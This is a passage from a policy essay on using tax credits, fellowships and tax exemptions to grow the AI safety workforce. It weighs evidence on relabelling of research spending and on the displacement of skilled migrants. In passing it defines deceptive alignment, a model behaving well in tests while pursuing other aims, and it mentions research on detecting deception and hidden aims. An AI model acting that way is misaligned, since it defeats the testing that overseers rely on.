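Higher pay can attract students only if they know about it. To see whether applicants are told about pay, Romer had an assistant begin applications to the top ten American graduate departments in each of six scientific subjects. None of the 60 sent information about graduates' salaries, even after a reminder, whereas seven of the top ten business schools included it in their application packs. AI safety employers now publish pay ranges in their job advertisements, so salaries are easier to find. The number of such jobs in five years matters as much to someone choosing a doctorate, and it will be much harder to find out.

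Universities can also limit the supply of specialists even when students want to change direction. In the 1990s, 12% of white American students started university intending to study natural sciences and 9% engineering, but only 8% and 5% graduated in those subjects. Romer attributes part of this loss to universities keeping science courses difficult and not expanding them. In comparable second-level courses at selective universities, 54% of students received an A or a B in mathematics, compared with 85% in English. There was no lasting growth in computer science degrees between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, although personal computers and the internet were spreading quickly.

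American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995, and foreign students accounted for much of the increase. Doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while those awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. These figures are thirty years old, but if AI safety training expanded in the same way, it would help AISI far more than the American centre, because of the centre's citizenship rule.

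Romer's own proposals would pay for training directly. He suggested grants to universities that increase the share of students who graduate in science and engineering, and a new kind of fellowship for students who go on to graduate school. He wanted governments to set measurable goals so that they could expand the programmes that worked and close the rest.

Short paid fellowships are a faster version of this idea for AI safety, because they can take people who already know machine learning or computer security and give them supervised work in the new field. A government can also pay for a chosen number of places, whereas a tax break goes to everyone who qualifies. If the places go to people who would otherwise have worked on something else, the fellowships increase the supply of specialists and should help hold pay down.

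Counting the fellows who later work in AI safety would overstate what a programme achieves, since applicants are already interested and some would have found a job in the field without it. A programme with more applicants than places could get a better estimate cheaply by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, much as Del Carpio and colleagues compared Malaysian applicants on either side of a cutoff. If 60% of those just accepted and 40% of those just rejected worked in AI safety three years later, the programme would have added one specialist for every five places.

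The number of supervisors is the most likely limit on how fast such programmes can grow. If one in ten of the roughly 600 people who work full-time on technical AI safety supervised two fellows a year, the field could train 120 people annually, a fifth of its size. Those supervisors are also the people developers most want to hire. A tax credit that helped developers hire them could leave fewer people to train new fellows, unless it also paid for the time they spent supervising.

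## Tax credits for companies, and deciding what counts as safety work

The most detailed proposals for an AI safety tax incentive would cut taxes for AI developers, not their employees. The proposals' main purpose is to get developers to do more safety research, and a larger workforce would be a side effect. A tax office would have to distinguish safety work from a developer's other work. Other tax breaks that depended on similar judgements have often paid for activities they were not meant to support.

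### The American proposals

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Under its *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company would qualify only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year, published its findings with sensitive parts removed, and kept a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would run the credit and could consult NIST on definitions. The credit would end after ten years.

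The group argues that developers spend too little on safety because they pay for the research while everyone benefits from it. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to put the credit into that year's reconciliation package, since Republicans had almost no interest in new rules for AI companies. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending laws with a simple majority. Congress passed the package in July 2025 without the credit, and no bill for one appears to have followed. Several recent proposals in Congress would instead raise money from AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, share-based tax on large AI companies,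 and a call from Senator Elizabeth Warren for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.

Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, make the other proposal in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article. They estimate that for every dollar developers spend on safety, they spend tens to hundreds of dollars on more powerful systems. They argue that regulation forcing developers to bear the cost of accidents is largely unavailable, because policymakers think it would hold back only American firms. A tax incentive could make safety research profitable without making capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, unprofitable. They propose a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy safe AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety projects. A year earlier, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers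 for a Safer AI Future* had also proposed escalating tax penalties for companies that didn't comply with safety standards.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, bases the research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into drugs for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs have won approval since. Arbel points out that pharmaceutical companies already had plenty of money, so the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks a safety credit could have the same effect when a research director decides who gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

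The comparison is probably too favourable. The act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so those drugs can't be attributed to the tax credit alone. Rarity is also fairly easy to establish by counting patients, and a regulator decides whether the drug works, but nobody does the equivalent of either for AI safety research.

Arbel suggests giving customers a tax credit of perhaps 10% on AI services that pass a safety certification, similar to the American credits for energy-efficient appliances. Those credits led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products, and he hopes foreign AI developers would respond in the same way. A refrigerator's electricity use is easy to measure, but Arbel's certificate would cover properties with no agreed test, such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. He would start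 with common-sense requirements and update them every six or twelve months. The credit would also be expensive. If customers spent $10 billion on certified services, the government would give up $1 billion without paying directly for any research. But the credit would create demand for people to do the certifying, and a public institute would have to compete for them.

### What the 25% would reward

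Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. A 25% credit on the increase gives it $10 million. Another developer that had already planned the same increase also gets $10 million, and the government can't tell the two apart.

It isn't clear that the credit would apply only to the increase in a company's spending. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the plan for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending and calculates the credit as 25% of the full amount, without mentioning what the company spent the year before. On that reading, a company that spent more than it did the previous year would get a credit on all its qualifying spending.

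| Safety spending last year | Safety spending this year | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $140m | $10m | $35m |
| $100m | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| $100m | $101m | $0.25m | $25.25m |
| $60m | $100m | $10m | $25m |

The last row could describe a company that had cut its safety spending from $100 million to $60 million and then restored it. Over those two years it would have spent $40 million less than a company that stayed at $100 million, yet only the company that made the cut would have earned a credit. A real cut of that size would drive researchers away, so few developers would try it. But they could report the same spending pattern by delaying purchases of computing time, or by describing less of their work as safety research in one year and more in the next.

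A credit on the increase also gives a company little incentive to do more safety research when its spending is rising anyway. An extra $1 million of research this year earns $250,000, but it also raises next year's baseline by $1 million, which cuts next year's credit by $250,000. The company gains only by having the money a year earlier. If money is worth 10% a year to it, the gain is about $23,000, so the 25% credit reduces the cost of the extra research by only about 2%.

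The company would still receive a large credit for growth it had already planned. If its $100 million safety budget grew by 21% a year, the recent growth rate of the technical AI safety workforce, it would receive $5.25 million the following year. Fixing the baseline at one year's spending would restore the full 25% incentive, but in a field growing this fast, the government would soon be paying for a quarter of almost all safety spending.

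Haykel also describes the $10 million in his example as income that the developer wouldn't pay tax on. At the federal rate of 21%, that would save the developer $2.1 million, about a fifth of what a $10 million credit would save. This is probably loose wording, since he calls the incentive a tax credit throughout. Developers making a loss have no tax bill to reduce, so he suggests that they could receive the credit in cash or sell it.

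### Safety research that is also product research

A tax office that administers an ordinary research credit has to decide whether work is research. For a safety credit, it would also have to separate safety research from other research, though the same people may do both in the same week. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, might reveal that a model has a hidden aim, or show an engineer why the model keeps making the same mistake in code. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, helps prevent misuse and also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions is a central aim of alignment research, and it also makes a chatbot more valuable to customers.

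An inspector could check that an engineer worked on one of these projects and what she earned. Her purpose would be much harder to check, and often she would have both purposes.

Measuring results wouldn't settle what counts as safety work either. Arbel acknowledges that scores on safety tests tend to rise as models become more capable, so a developer can make ordinary progress look like progress on safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed federal framework for advanced AI, points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or even a model's ability to help make biological weapons. The framework would have the US testing centre develop them later with the companies it tests, but a tax credit would need workable definitions in its first year.

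Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of qualifying research: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between humans and AI. Research on collaboration could include much of the design work on any AI product, and privacy research often helps a company meet legal duties it already has. A company free to choose among the eight would naturally claim the credit for the research it already most wanted to do.

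A narrower credit could cover only the research that companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to predict which research that is by looking at companies' incentives. That is a better starting point than a list of everything related to safety. But a company's priorities can change in a year, and tax law usually changes more slowly.

Checking companies' claims would itself require experts. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel, notes that tax authorities may lack the technical knowledge to judge claims about AI and might have to retrain staff or rely on outsiders. If the IRS asked NIST for help, the reviewers would probably be the evaluators the government is short of.

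### The Dutch skills test

The Netherlands once tried to define scarce expertise for its 30% ruling, which until 2012 required recruits from abroad to have specific expertise that was hard to find in the Dutch labour market. Giarola and colleagues describe how loosely this worked. A recruit's occupation had to fall into one of seven broad categories, which included top managers, scientists, product specialists, teachers at international schools, and senior or middle managers whom a company was rotating between countries. The seventh was "other", for anyone else the authorities considered highly skilled.

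Yearly applications to the scheme rose from 8,000 in 2002 to 12,000 in 2009. After five years the authorities were supposed to check that a recruit's skills were still scarce, but almost everyone who had stayed that long got the extension automatically. It is less clear how many people failed the test when they first applied. The government eventually admitted that employers were using the scheme more widely than it had intended, partly because court rulings had broadened the meaning of "specific expertise".

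In 2012 the government replaced the test with a minimum salary, and arrivals just above that salary more than doubled. The new rule was clearer but not much stricter, since over 94% of the existing recipients it covered earned enough to pass. It exempted people in research and education, so someone still had to decide who belonged to those sectors.

A rule for AI safety would face the same pressure. Employers would apply for borderline cases, officials would approve some of them, and later applicants would cite those approvals. A category such as "human-AI collaboration" could easily become a catch-all, as "other" did.

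### How much relabelling happens

Relabelling means describing existing work or spending differently so that it qualifies for a tax break. The clearest measurement of relabelling comes from China, where a company that spent a large enough share of its revenue on research could pay 15% tax on all its profits, instead of 33% before 2008 or 25% afterwards. From 2008 the required share was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium firms and 6% for small firms.

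The incentive to relabel was strongest for firms just below the threshold. For example, a large firm with 1 billion yuan in revenue, 100 million in profit and 28 million in research spending could save 10 million in tax by relabeling 2 million of office costs as research, which would bring it to the 3% threshold.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, could detect relabelling because Chinese accounting rules treat research as a type of administrative expense. Among firms that had just reached the threshold, research spending was unusually high and other administrative spending was unusually low. Using a model of how firms choose between doing more research and relabelling other expenses, they estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% at the 10th percentile of firms to 42.3%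 at the 90th. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled most.

The 24.2% figure comes from a model, but it hardly changed when the economists assumed that a quarter of the fall in other administrative spending was genuine. It is still a poor forecast for AI safety, because the companies were Chinese manufacturers and the tax cut applied to their whole profit. In the model, bigger tax cuts led to more relabelling, so a 25% credit on only the increase in spending would give companies less reason to relabel than the Chinese scheme did. A 25% credit on all spending, available to any company that spent $1 more than last year, would create the same kind of threshold as the Chinese scheme.

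The British government long overlooked this problem in its research tax relief. The tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud cost £338 million in 2020–21. After auditing a random sample of claims, it raised the estimate to £1.13 billion, or 16.7% of the value of all claims, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). About half of the claims contained an error, and HMRC rejected a quarter of them entirely, according to Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024). Critics have highlighted claims for footballers' wages, according to *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026).

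These figures include honest mistakes as well as deliberate relabelling, so they aren't directly comparable with the Chinese estimate. HMRC put error and fraud at 25.8% of the value of claims from small and medium-sized firms, but 4.6% for large ones. Big AI developers have professional tax departments, so they would probably be closer to the lower figure.

The rate of fraud and error in R&D claims has fallen since HMRC tightened the rules. It was 17.6% in 2021–22 and 9.9% in 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC's estimate for 2024–25 was 5.9%, or £481 million, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. However, the estimates can change substantially once audits finish, and the National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, still would not approve this spending without reservation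 in *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*.

A low error rate also wouldn't rule out companies stretching a definition openly and with legal advice, as Meta appears to have done with the US research credit. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026), found that Meta classifies its AI data centres as "pilot models" that might fail. That lets it claim the credit for the chips it buys, as if they were supplies for an experiment. Meta's research credit rose from $700 million in 2023 to $2 billion in 2024, when it adopted this approach, and $3.9 billion in 2025.

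Some of that rise may reflect more research, since Meta spent $57 billion on research and development last year. The company says it uses incentives that Congress created to encourage this kind of investment, and the IRS does not appear to have ruled on the claim. But people in Meta's finance department questioned whether the claim would survive an audit, and Meta warns investors that the IRS could reject its research credits. Former congressman James Shannon, the credit's original sponsor, said it was meant to encourage investment in people and knowledge (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Saved Nearly $4 Billion In Taxes Last Year*). Meta's claims equaled about 12% of the credit's expected national cost in 2025.

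If a government wants more AI safety specialists, the credit should therefore cover wages but not chips. Otherwise most of the money could go on computing power, especially since the same cluster can run safety tests and train new products. Developers are already asking for broader rules. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion piece, supports OpenAI's request to count computing capacity that a company reserves in someone else's data centre.

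Limiting a credit to wages wouldn't remove the problem. Most companies claim the US research credit mainly for the pay of researchers and engineers, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Como a Meta usa data centers de IA para reduzir bilhões em impostos* (2026), a Portuguese version of the New York Times report. Meta's claim included $4.1 billion of stock options that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, exercised in 2013, on the grounds that he had helped invent features such as Facebook's News Feed. The IRS is trying to recover $355 million.

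### What defenders say

Arbel takes the relabelling objection seriously and says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed audits and outside attestation to address it. He also argues that developers already spend as much as they want on capability research, so it would make no sense for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, particularly when getting caught would embarrass them.

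This doesn't rule out relabelling, because a company can relabel work without diverting anything. Its engineers can carry on as before while an accountant records their time under another heading. Arbel's point about embarrassment is stronger. Safety researchers inside a developer would know if their employer was exaggerating their work, and some have criticised employers publicly. One leader of OpenAI's disbanded team wrote when he resigned that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

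Haykel expects the publication rule to help, since outsiders could judge whether the research was meaningful. Papers would show that the work took place but not how much of the payroll it used. In the Chinese study, most companies that exaggerated were also doing some real research. Publication is also least useful for the most sensitive evaluations, such as tests of whether a model can help make weapons, because a developer would have to redact the details.

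Eyal and Arbel argue that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability research. As Narotzki summarises their plan, the government would start with broad, verifiable categories of spending and refine them as the field matures. The British record partly supports this, since error and fraud fell by about two-thirds in three years once HMRC began to check properly. The Dutch record suggests that broad categories can also grow broader, and companies that benefit from them will lobby to keep them.

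The defenders' best argument may be that a scheme can be worthwhile even when people abuse it. In China, firms that qualified because of the tax cut also raised their real research spending, by 16.4% for the median firm. Chen and colleagues calculate that fairly modest benefits to other companies would justify the cost. A government could accept some relabelling if the remaining safety research was valuable enough and developers wouldn't have done it anyway.

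### Four ways to draw the line

An incentive for AI safety could define who qualifies in several ways, whether it went to companies or to workers.

| Test | Whom it lets in | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Anyone whose employer describes the job as safety work | Evaluators with general titles, such as NIST's "IT Specialist" |
| Accredited employer | Everyone on the payroll, including administrators | Safety staff at companies, universities and new organisations that aren't on the list |
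| Minimum salary | Well-paid people in any field | Junior evaluators and many charity staff |
| Certified project | People on work that officials recognise in advance | Urgent work, and small groups with no time to apply |

A test based on the job is the easiest to manipulate, because the employer writes the job description. It is also the most expensive to get wrong. If Britain exempted 30% of a foreign recruit's pay from income tax, each product engineer that a developer relabelled as a safety engineer would cost the government at least £35,100 a year in lost tax at Anthropic's London salaries.

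Mistakes under an employer test would be much cheaper. If the list included only AISI and a few nonprofit evaluators, an office manager from abroad earning £40,000 would also qualify, but the exemption would save her only £2,400 a year. Officials could check every organisation on such a short list. Chen and colleagues found that concentrating audits on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly, and can make a scheme with a threshold cheaper than an ordinary credit open to everyone.

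An employer list is much weaker if it includes developers. The government could accredit a developer's safety team instead of the whole company, but teams change, as OpenAI's did, and managers can move people to product work without telling the tax office. Officials would also have to decide whether to add each new organisation that applied, and those already on the list might prefer to keep it short.

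Salary is the easiest thing to verify, but it can't be used to tell whether someone works on safety. A minimum salary like Sweden's would favour the developers over AISI, so a maximum would work better. Limiting the exemption to people earning up to £145,000 would cover AISI's whole pay scale and exclude the developers' advertised London salaries. The exemption would still need a second test to exclude people in unrelated jobs, such as accountants and dentists, and a developer could get round the salary limit by offering a lower salary and more shares.

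Certifying projects is the most precise of the four methods, and the only one that looks at the work itself. It suits a credit for companies, since a developer could apply before starting a project and explain why it wouldn't do the work without the credit. But reviewing applications would take time. If the American testing centre spent one person's working week on each of 200 applications a year, it would need more than four full-time reviewers, and it probably has only about 30 staff.

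## Where the additional workers come from

Even if only genuine safety staff can claim a tax break, it may add fewer people to the workforce than the number who claim it. Suppose a foreign evaluator joins AISI because of an exemption. AISI might otherwise have hired a British applicant. She also leaves a gap where she worked before, which might be an institute abroad, another safety employer in London or a different branch of research.

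### Local workers passed over

Giarola and colleagues recount that in 2011 the Dutch state secretary for finance described "signals from the border regions" that employers were choosing foreigners over Dutch applicants. According to these complaints, the only reason was that foreigners could claim the 30% ruling.

The complaint is plausible, because a tax break for foreigners makes them cheaper to hire. A British evaluator on £110,000 takes home about £72,400. With a 30% exemption, a foreigner would take home the same from a salary of about £88,000, so an employer free to set each person's pay could save about £22,000 a year by hiring the foreigner. AISI's published pay scale would limit this, but a company or charity might have no such scale.

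The Dutch government responded with the 150-kilometre rule. This removed the advantage of a recruit from Antwerp but not of one from Madrid, who still cost less than an equally good Dutch applicant. The government also made it harder for Dutch people returning from abroad to claim the tax break. It had been shortening the relief by any time they had worked in the Netherlands in the past ten years, and it now counted the past 25. It made these changes in response to a complaint about fairness, and the "signals" don't show how many Dutch applicants had lost out.

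*Preferential Tax Schemes and High-Skilled Immigration*, a briefing for Finland by Kauhanen and Ropponen, concludes that skilled immigration generally doesn't harm local workers' pay or jobs. But harm is more likely where the number of posts is fixed, as it was in American mathematics in the 1990s.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 336 settled in the US, which already had about 29,400 active mathematicians. The immigrants increased the total by only about 1%, but they worked mostly in a few fields and published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans.

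Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields during decades of isolation from each other. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans with closer and weaker matches.

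An American whose work matched the Soviet mix of research perfectly published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. That comes to 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average American's output. But few Americans' work matched that closely. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with Soviet research was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

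Émigré mathematicians competed with Americans partly for jobs. In a survey of mathematics departments for 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired staff, and 12% of new American PhDs were unemployed. Established American mathematicians in the affected fields became more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, so the total number of papers hardly grew.

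Mathematicians also competed for journal space, and would have done so to some extent even if the émigrés had stayed in Moscow. Borjas and Doran tried to separate the two effects by comparing countries. Among the ten with the largest mathematical communities, losses were greater where émigrés made up a larger share of the field and where mathematicians published more in international journals. The pattern was much weaker across all 26 countries they studied.

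After Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany and Austria for the US, American inventors patented more in the chemists' fields. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced 26 émigré chemistry professors and compared American patents in 60 technology classes where they had patented with 106 classes where only other German chemists had. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' classes.

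Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, the economists also predicted their fields from the patents that dismissed chemists had obtained before 1933, when nobody could have been planning for an American career. This method gave a larger estimated increase, 71%. The estimates shrank most when the economists allowed each class to have its own earlier trend, so the exact size is uncertain.

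The growth came from people drawn to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors did not become more productive. Borjas and Doran had also found no gain for established researchers, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. They differ because chemistry had room for newcomers, while universities had few posts in mathematics. Companies could hire more chemists if their inventions sold, and a patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants.

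**Swiss firms.** Between 1999 and 2004 Switzerland gradually removed its restrictions on workers who commuted from neighbouring EU countries. Before that, a firm could hire a commuter only after showing that it couldn't find an equally qualified resident. *The Abolition of Immigration Restrictions and the Performance of Firms and Workers* (Beerli, Ruffner and colleagues, 2021) compares places near the border with places farther away, where few commuters worked.

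The reform increased the number of foreign workers within 15 minutes of the border by the equivalent of 10% of total 1998 employment. Two-thirds of the new commuters were highly educated, yet the pay of highly educated Swiss workers rose by about 5%, and the economists could rule out a fall in their employment. Firms expanded, did more research and created management jobs, many of which went to Swiss workers. The gains were concentrated in firms that had reported a shortage of skilled staff before the reform.

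Some of this growth may have come at the expense of regions farther from the border, although Swiss workers' moves did not fit that explanation. The reform also left the commuters' tax treatment unchanged. It removed a barrier that had kept foreigners out, whereas a tax exemption for new arrivals would make them cheaper to hire than local applicants. The Swiss results may therefore be too optimistic a guide to the effects of a tax break.

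Other conditions mattered too. Beerli and colleagues contrast Switzerland with Germany, which opened its border region to Czech commuters in 1991 and saw local employment fall sharply in the short run. The Czech workers were mostly less educated, the change was unexpected, and the German and Czech economies were both in transition. Switzerland announced its reform in advance, at a time of low unemployment and high demand for skills.

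The roughly 1,100 people who work full-time on AI safety have very different kinds of employers. A public institute with a fixed budget, like a mathematics department, has a set number of jobs. If AISI can pay for 40 technical staff, it will employ 40 with or without a tax break, so hiring three more foreign recruits means hiring three fewer British ones. AISI may still gain if the foreign recruits are better at the work, but the workforce doesn't grow.

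The institute would look more like a Swiss firm if it had money for posts it couldn't fill. The American centre has reported such a shortage, although it can't hire foreigners. Before introducing a tax break, the British government could check how many posts AISI has advertised without finding a suitable candidate.

Developers can expand much more easily, and so can some nonprofits when donors are willing to pay. A foreign researcher who starts a new line of work there could attract others to it, as the chemists did. Because the field is so small, 100 arrivals would add 9% to AI safety worldwide, compared with the 1% that the Soviet émigrés added to American mathematics.

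### Other countries losing staff

The opening of the Swiss border also affected the employers that workers left. *How Do Firms Adjust to Negative Labor Supply Shocks?* (Dicarlo, 2022) compares Italian firms close to Switzerland with firms farther away. The firms near the border lost an extra 12% of their workforce, and their survival rate was 2.5 percentage points lower. Those that survived replaced the workers they lost and invested in more equipment, but became less productive and paid lower wages. The damage was greatest in firms that relied on skilled workers, probably because new staff lacked knowledge specific to the firm.

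In France, by contrast, *The Equilibrium Effects of Workers' Outside Employment Options* (Hafner and Hedtrich, 2024) found no overall fall in employment near the Swiss border. Pay rose for low- and middle-skilled workers because the better jobs across the border put pressure on local employers to pay more.

An AI institute probably resembles the Italian firms that relied on skilled workers. If it has five evaluators and two leave for London, it may need a year or more to train replacements in its testing tools and rebuild its contacts with developers. It also couldn't raise pay in response unless its government gave it more money.

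The government that lost those evaluators might respond with its own tax break. Suppose Britain and another country with identical taxes each have 100 foreign evaluators earning £110,000, and each collects £3.34 million a year from them in income tax. Britain then introduces the 30% exemption, and at an elasticity of 0.7 about 14 of the other country's evaluators move to Britain.

| | Evaluators in Britain | Evaluators in the other country | British income tax | Other country's income tax |
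|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 100 | 100 | £3.34m | £3.34m |
| Britain only | 114 | 86 | £2.07m | £2.87m |
| Both countries | 100 | 100 | £1.82m | £1.82m |

If the other country copies the exemption, the 14 evaluators no longer have a tax reason to stay in Britain. Both countries then have as many evaluators as they started with, but together they collect £3.04 million less each year, which the evaluators keep. Neither government can easily withdraw its exemption alone, because it would lose staff to the other.

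This process, which economists call tax competition, already affects other skilled workers. The EU Tax Observatory (2021) counted five preferential regimes for individuals in 1995 and 28 in 2021, and concluded that they cost other countries revenue. Business Finland's *Corporate tax benefits designed to attract innovative companies to Finland* describes a 2026 cut in the Finnish tax rate for foreign key employees from 32% to 25%, for up to seven years. Some highly mobile top earners who left the Netherlands went to countries that offered a tax break.

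The strong response in Denmark led Kleven and colleagues to warn that such schemes could cause severe tax competition. In a policy summary for IZA World of Labor, Simula and Trannoy fear a race to the bottom and want EU countries to cooperate on income tax. Teles and Brogueira de Sousa reach a similar judgement using an economic model in *Taxes and Migration Flows*. In their model, a country that adopts a preferential regime alone may gain or lose, but if many countries do so, income shifts from low-skilled to high-skilled workers.

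Nobody knows how far tax competition would go. Simula and Trannoy argue that this can't be predicted from migration elasticities, because it depends on how the response to tax changes as income rises. They simulate the US competing with a similar economy, with an average elasticity of 0.25 among the top 1% of earners. In one version, taxes on high earners stay close to what they would be without migration. In another, people earning more than about $2.9 million pay less tax as their income rises. Evaluators earn far less than that, and a rival government could cheaply copy a regime limited to a few hundred of them.

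Displacement of workers between countries arguably matters less in AI safety than in most industries. If a researcher in London finds a better way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, an institute in Ottawa or Tokyo can use it at almost no cost. When one country finds a flaw in a frontier model and the developer fixes it, every country that relies on the model benefits. Canada therefore loses less when a safety researcher moves to London than when a car engineer does.

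Attracting a researcher to Britain adds little to the world's AI safety if she would have produced the same result in Ottawa, but British taxpayers still pay for the move. A government that cares mainly about safer AI would do better to spend the money on training someone new or on computing power for researchers wherever they live.

A move could still add something if she did better work in London, with more colleagues and access to unreleased models. The Soviet mathematicians who came to the US published about 1.3 papers a year before 1992 and 1.6 afterwards, while the output of those who stayed fell. This comparison is biased in favor of the émigrés, because Borjas and Doran could identify them only if they published after 1992, while people who stayed and stopped publishing were still counted.

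Concentrating specialists in one place can also reduce the chance of finding flaws. If two institutes test a model independently and each has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%. Moving staff from the smaller institute to the larger one might raise the larger one's chance to 60%, but if the smaller one then had to stop testing, the combined chance would fall from 75% to 60%. But the institutes may use similar methods and miss the same flaws, which would make a second test less valuable.

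A government may also have reasons to pay for specialists who don't add to the worldwide total. Results from tests of unreleased models are often confidential, and those that concern weapons or cyberattacks may be classified. A government without evaluators has to rely on what developers and allies choose to tell it, and may be unable to judge whether they are right. If twenty evaluators move from Ottawa to London, Britain gains testing capacity of its own, but Canada has less. Building national capacity is a legitimate aim, but Canada shares it, so using tax incentives for this purpose leads back to tax competition.

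Governments could avoid some of that by lending staff to each other's institutes or testing models together. An evaluator on a one-year exchange would learn how the host institute works and bring that knowledge home. Governments could also agree not to offer tax breaks to each other's staff, but this would hold down evaluators' pay and would not stop developers from hiring them.

### Staff moving between safety employers

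When a safety specialist moves to another employer in the field, the workforce stays the same size. Geoffrey Irving took his expertise from a developer to the government when he left Google DeepMind for AISI, and his planned nonprofit in California would take it out of government again. Peter Wallich also left government when he moved to the Constellation Institute.

Whether the workforce grows depends on who fills the job the specialist leaves. Suppose AISI hires a researcher from Google DeepMind, DeepMind replaces her with someone from a nonprofit, and the nonprofit hires a recent graduate from another area of machine learning. Economists and sociologists call this a vacancy chain. The workforce has grown by one, although AISI's recruit was not new to the field. If the nonprofit can't find a replacement, the workforce hasn't grown, and the nonprofit has one fewer researcher.

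Developers can usually refill a post most easily. OpenAI, for example, can move in engineers from other teams because it doesn't always require safety experience. An institute that loses an evaluator may have to wait for a budget, a recruitment round and a security clearance. This suggests that a specialist who moves from a developer to an institute is more likely to increase the total workforce than one who moves the other way.

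A safety worker's move from a developer to an outside evaluator would still be a loss if the developer didn't replace her. Safety staff inside a company can change how it trains a model, while outside evaluators usually see the model after most of the training is finished. Three departures would cut a safety team of 15 by a fifth.

Britain could steer these moves by limiting an exemption to posts at public institutes and nonprofits. The exemption would then no longer help developers recruit abroad or outbid AISI. But it would draw few people away from developers. A developer would have to give a researcher on £260,000 a rise of about £28,700, or 11%, to offset an exemption worth £15,200 a year. It could afford that for anyone it badly wanted to keep, and most of its staff would need no rise, since they would still earn far more than at AISI.

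The exemption is most likely to draw people from jobs that pay about the same as AISI. If only public institutes qualified, many of these people would come from nonprofits and universities. That might weaken the independent groups that check AISI's work and develop tests it uses. Extending the exemption to nonprofits and universities would remove the tax reason to leave them for AISI, but each addition would make the exemption more expensive and the list of eligible employers harder to police.

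If the exemption covered only new arrivals, a British evaluator at AISI on £110,000 would take home £15,200 less than a foreign colleague doing the same job. Some British staff might then leave for a developer, which would be another kind of displacement. Opening the exemption to everyone in eligible posts would avoid this and resolve the Dutch complaint about local applicants, but so would a larger technical allowance.

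### Other research losing people to safety work

A tax break that draws people into AI safety takes them from whatever they would otherwise have done. Moser and colleagues found that most newcomers to the émigrés' fields had never patented in the chemical classes the study covered, which suggests that invention grew overall. But patents can't show whether those people left university teaching, another industry or a field where inventors rarely patent. Goolsbee's finding that federal research spending crowds out private research suggests that the losses to other work can be substantial when researchers are scarce.

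How much is lost when workers move into AI safety and evaluation depends on the work they leave. Someone who stops training more powerful models and starts testing them may reduce risk both by doing the new work and by slowing the work she left, although her former employer would probably replace her. A computer security specialist who stops protecting hospitals leaves the public less safe. A university lecturer who joins an institute no longer teaches the students who might have entered the field later.

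For most of machine learning, the loss of workers would be too small to notice. If even a small fraction of the 35,000 people who expressed interest in the US Tech Force are capable engineers, a scheme for 100 specialists would take only a small share of them. The loss could be serious in narrow specialities, such as the overlap between AI and biological weapons, where experts may already work for a defence laboratory or a public health agency.

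Security clearance makes this more likely. Because of the British residence requirements, the quickest way to fill a sensitive post is to hire someone who already has clearance, probably from another part of the government. A tax break for new arrivals wouldn't cause such a move, but an exemption for everyone in the occupation could. AISI would then gain an evaluator, but an intelligence agency would lose a specialist in cyberattacks.

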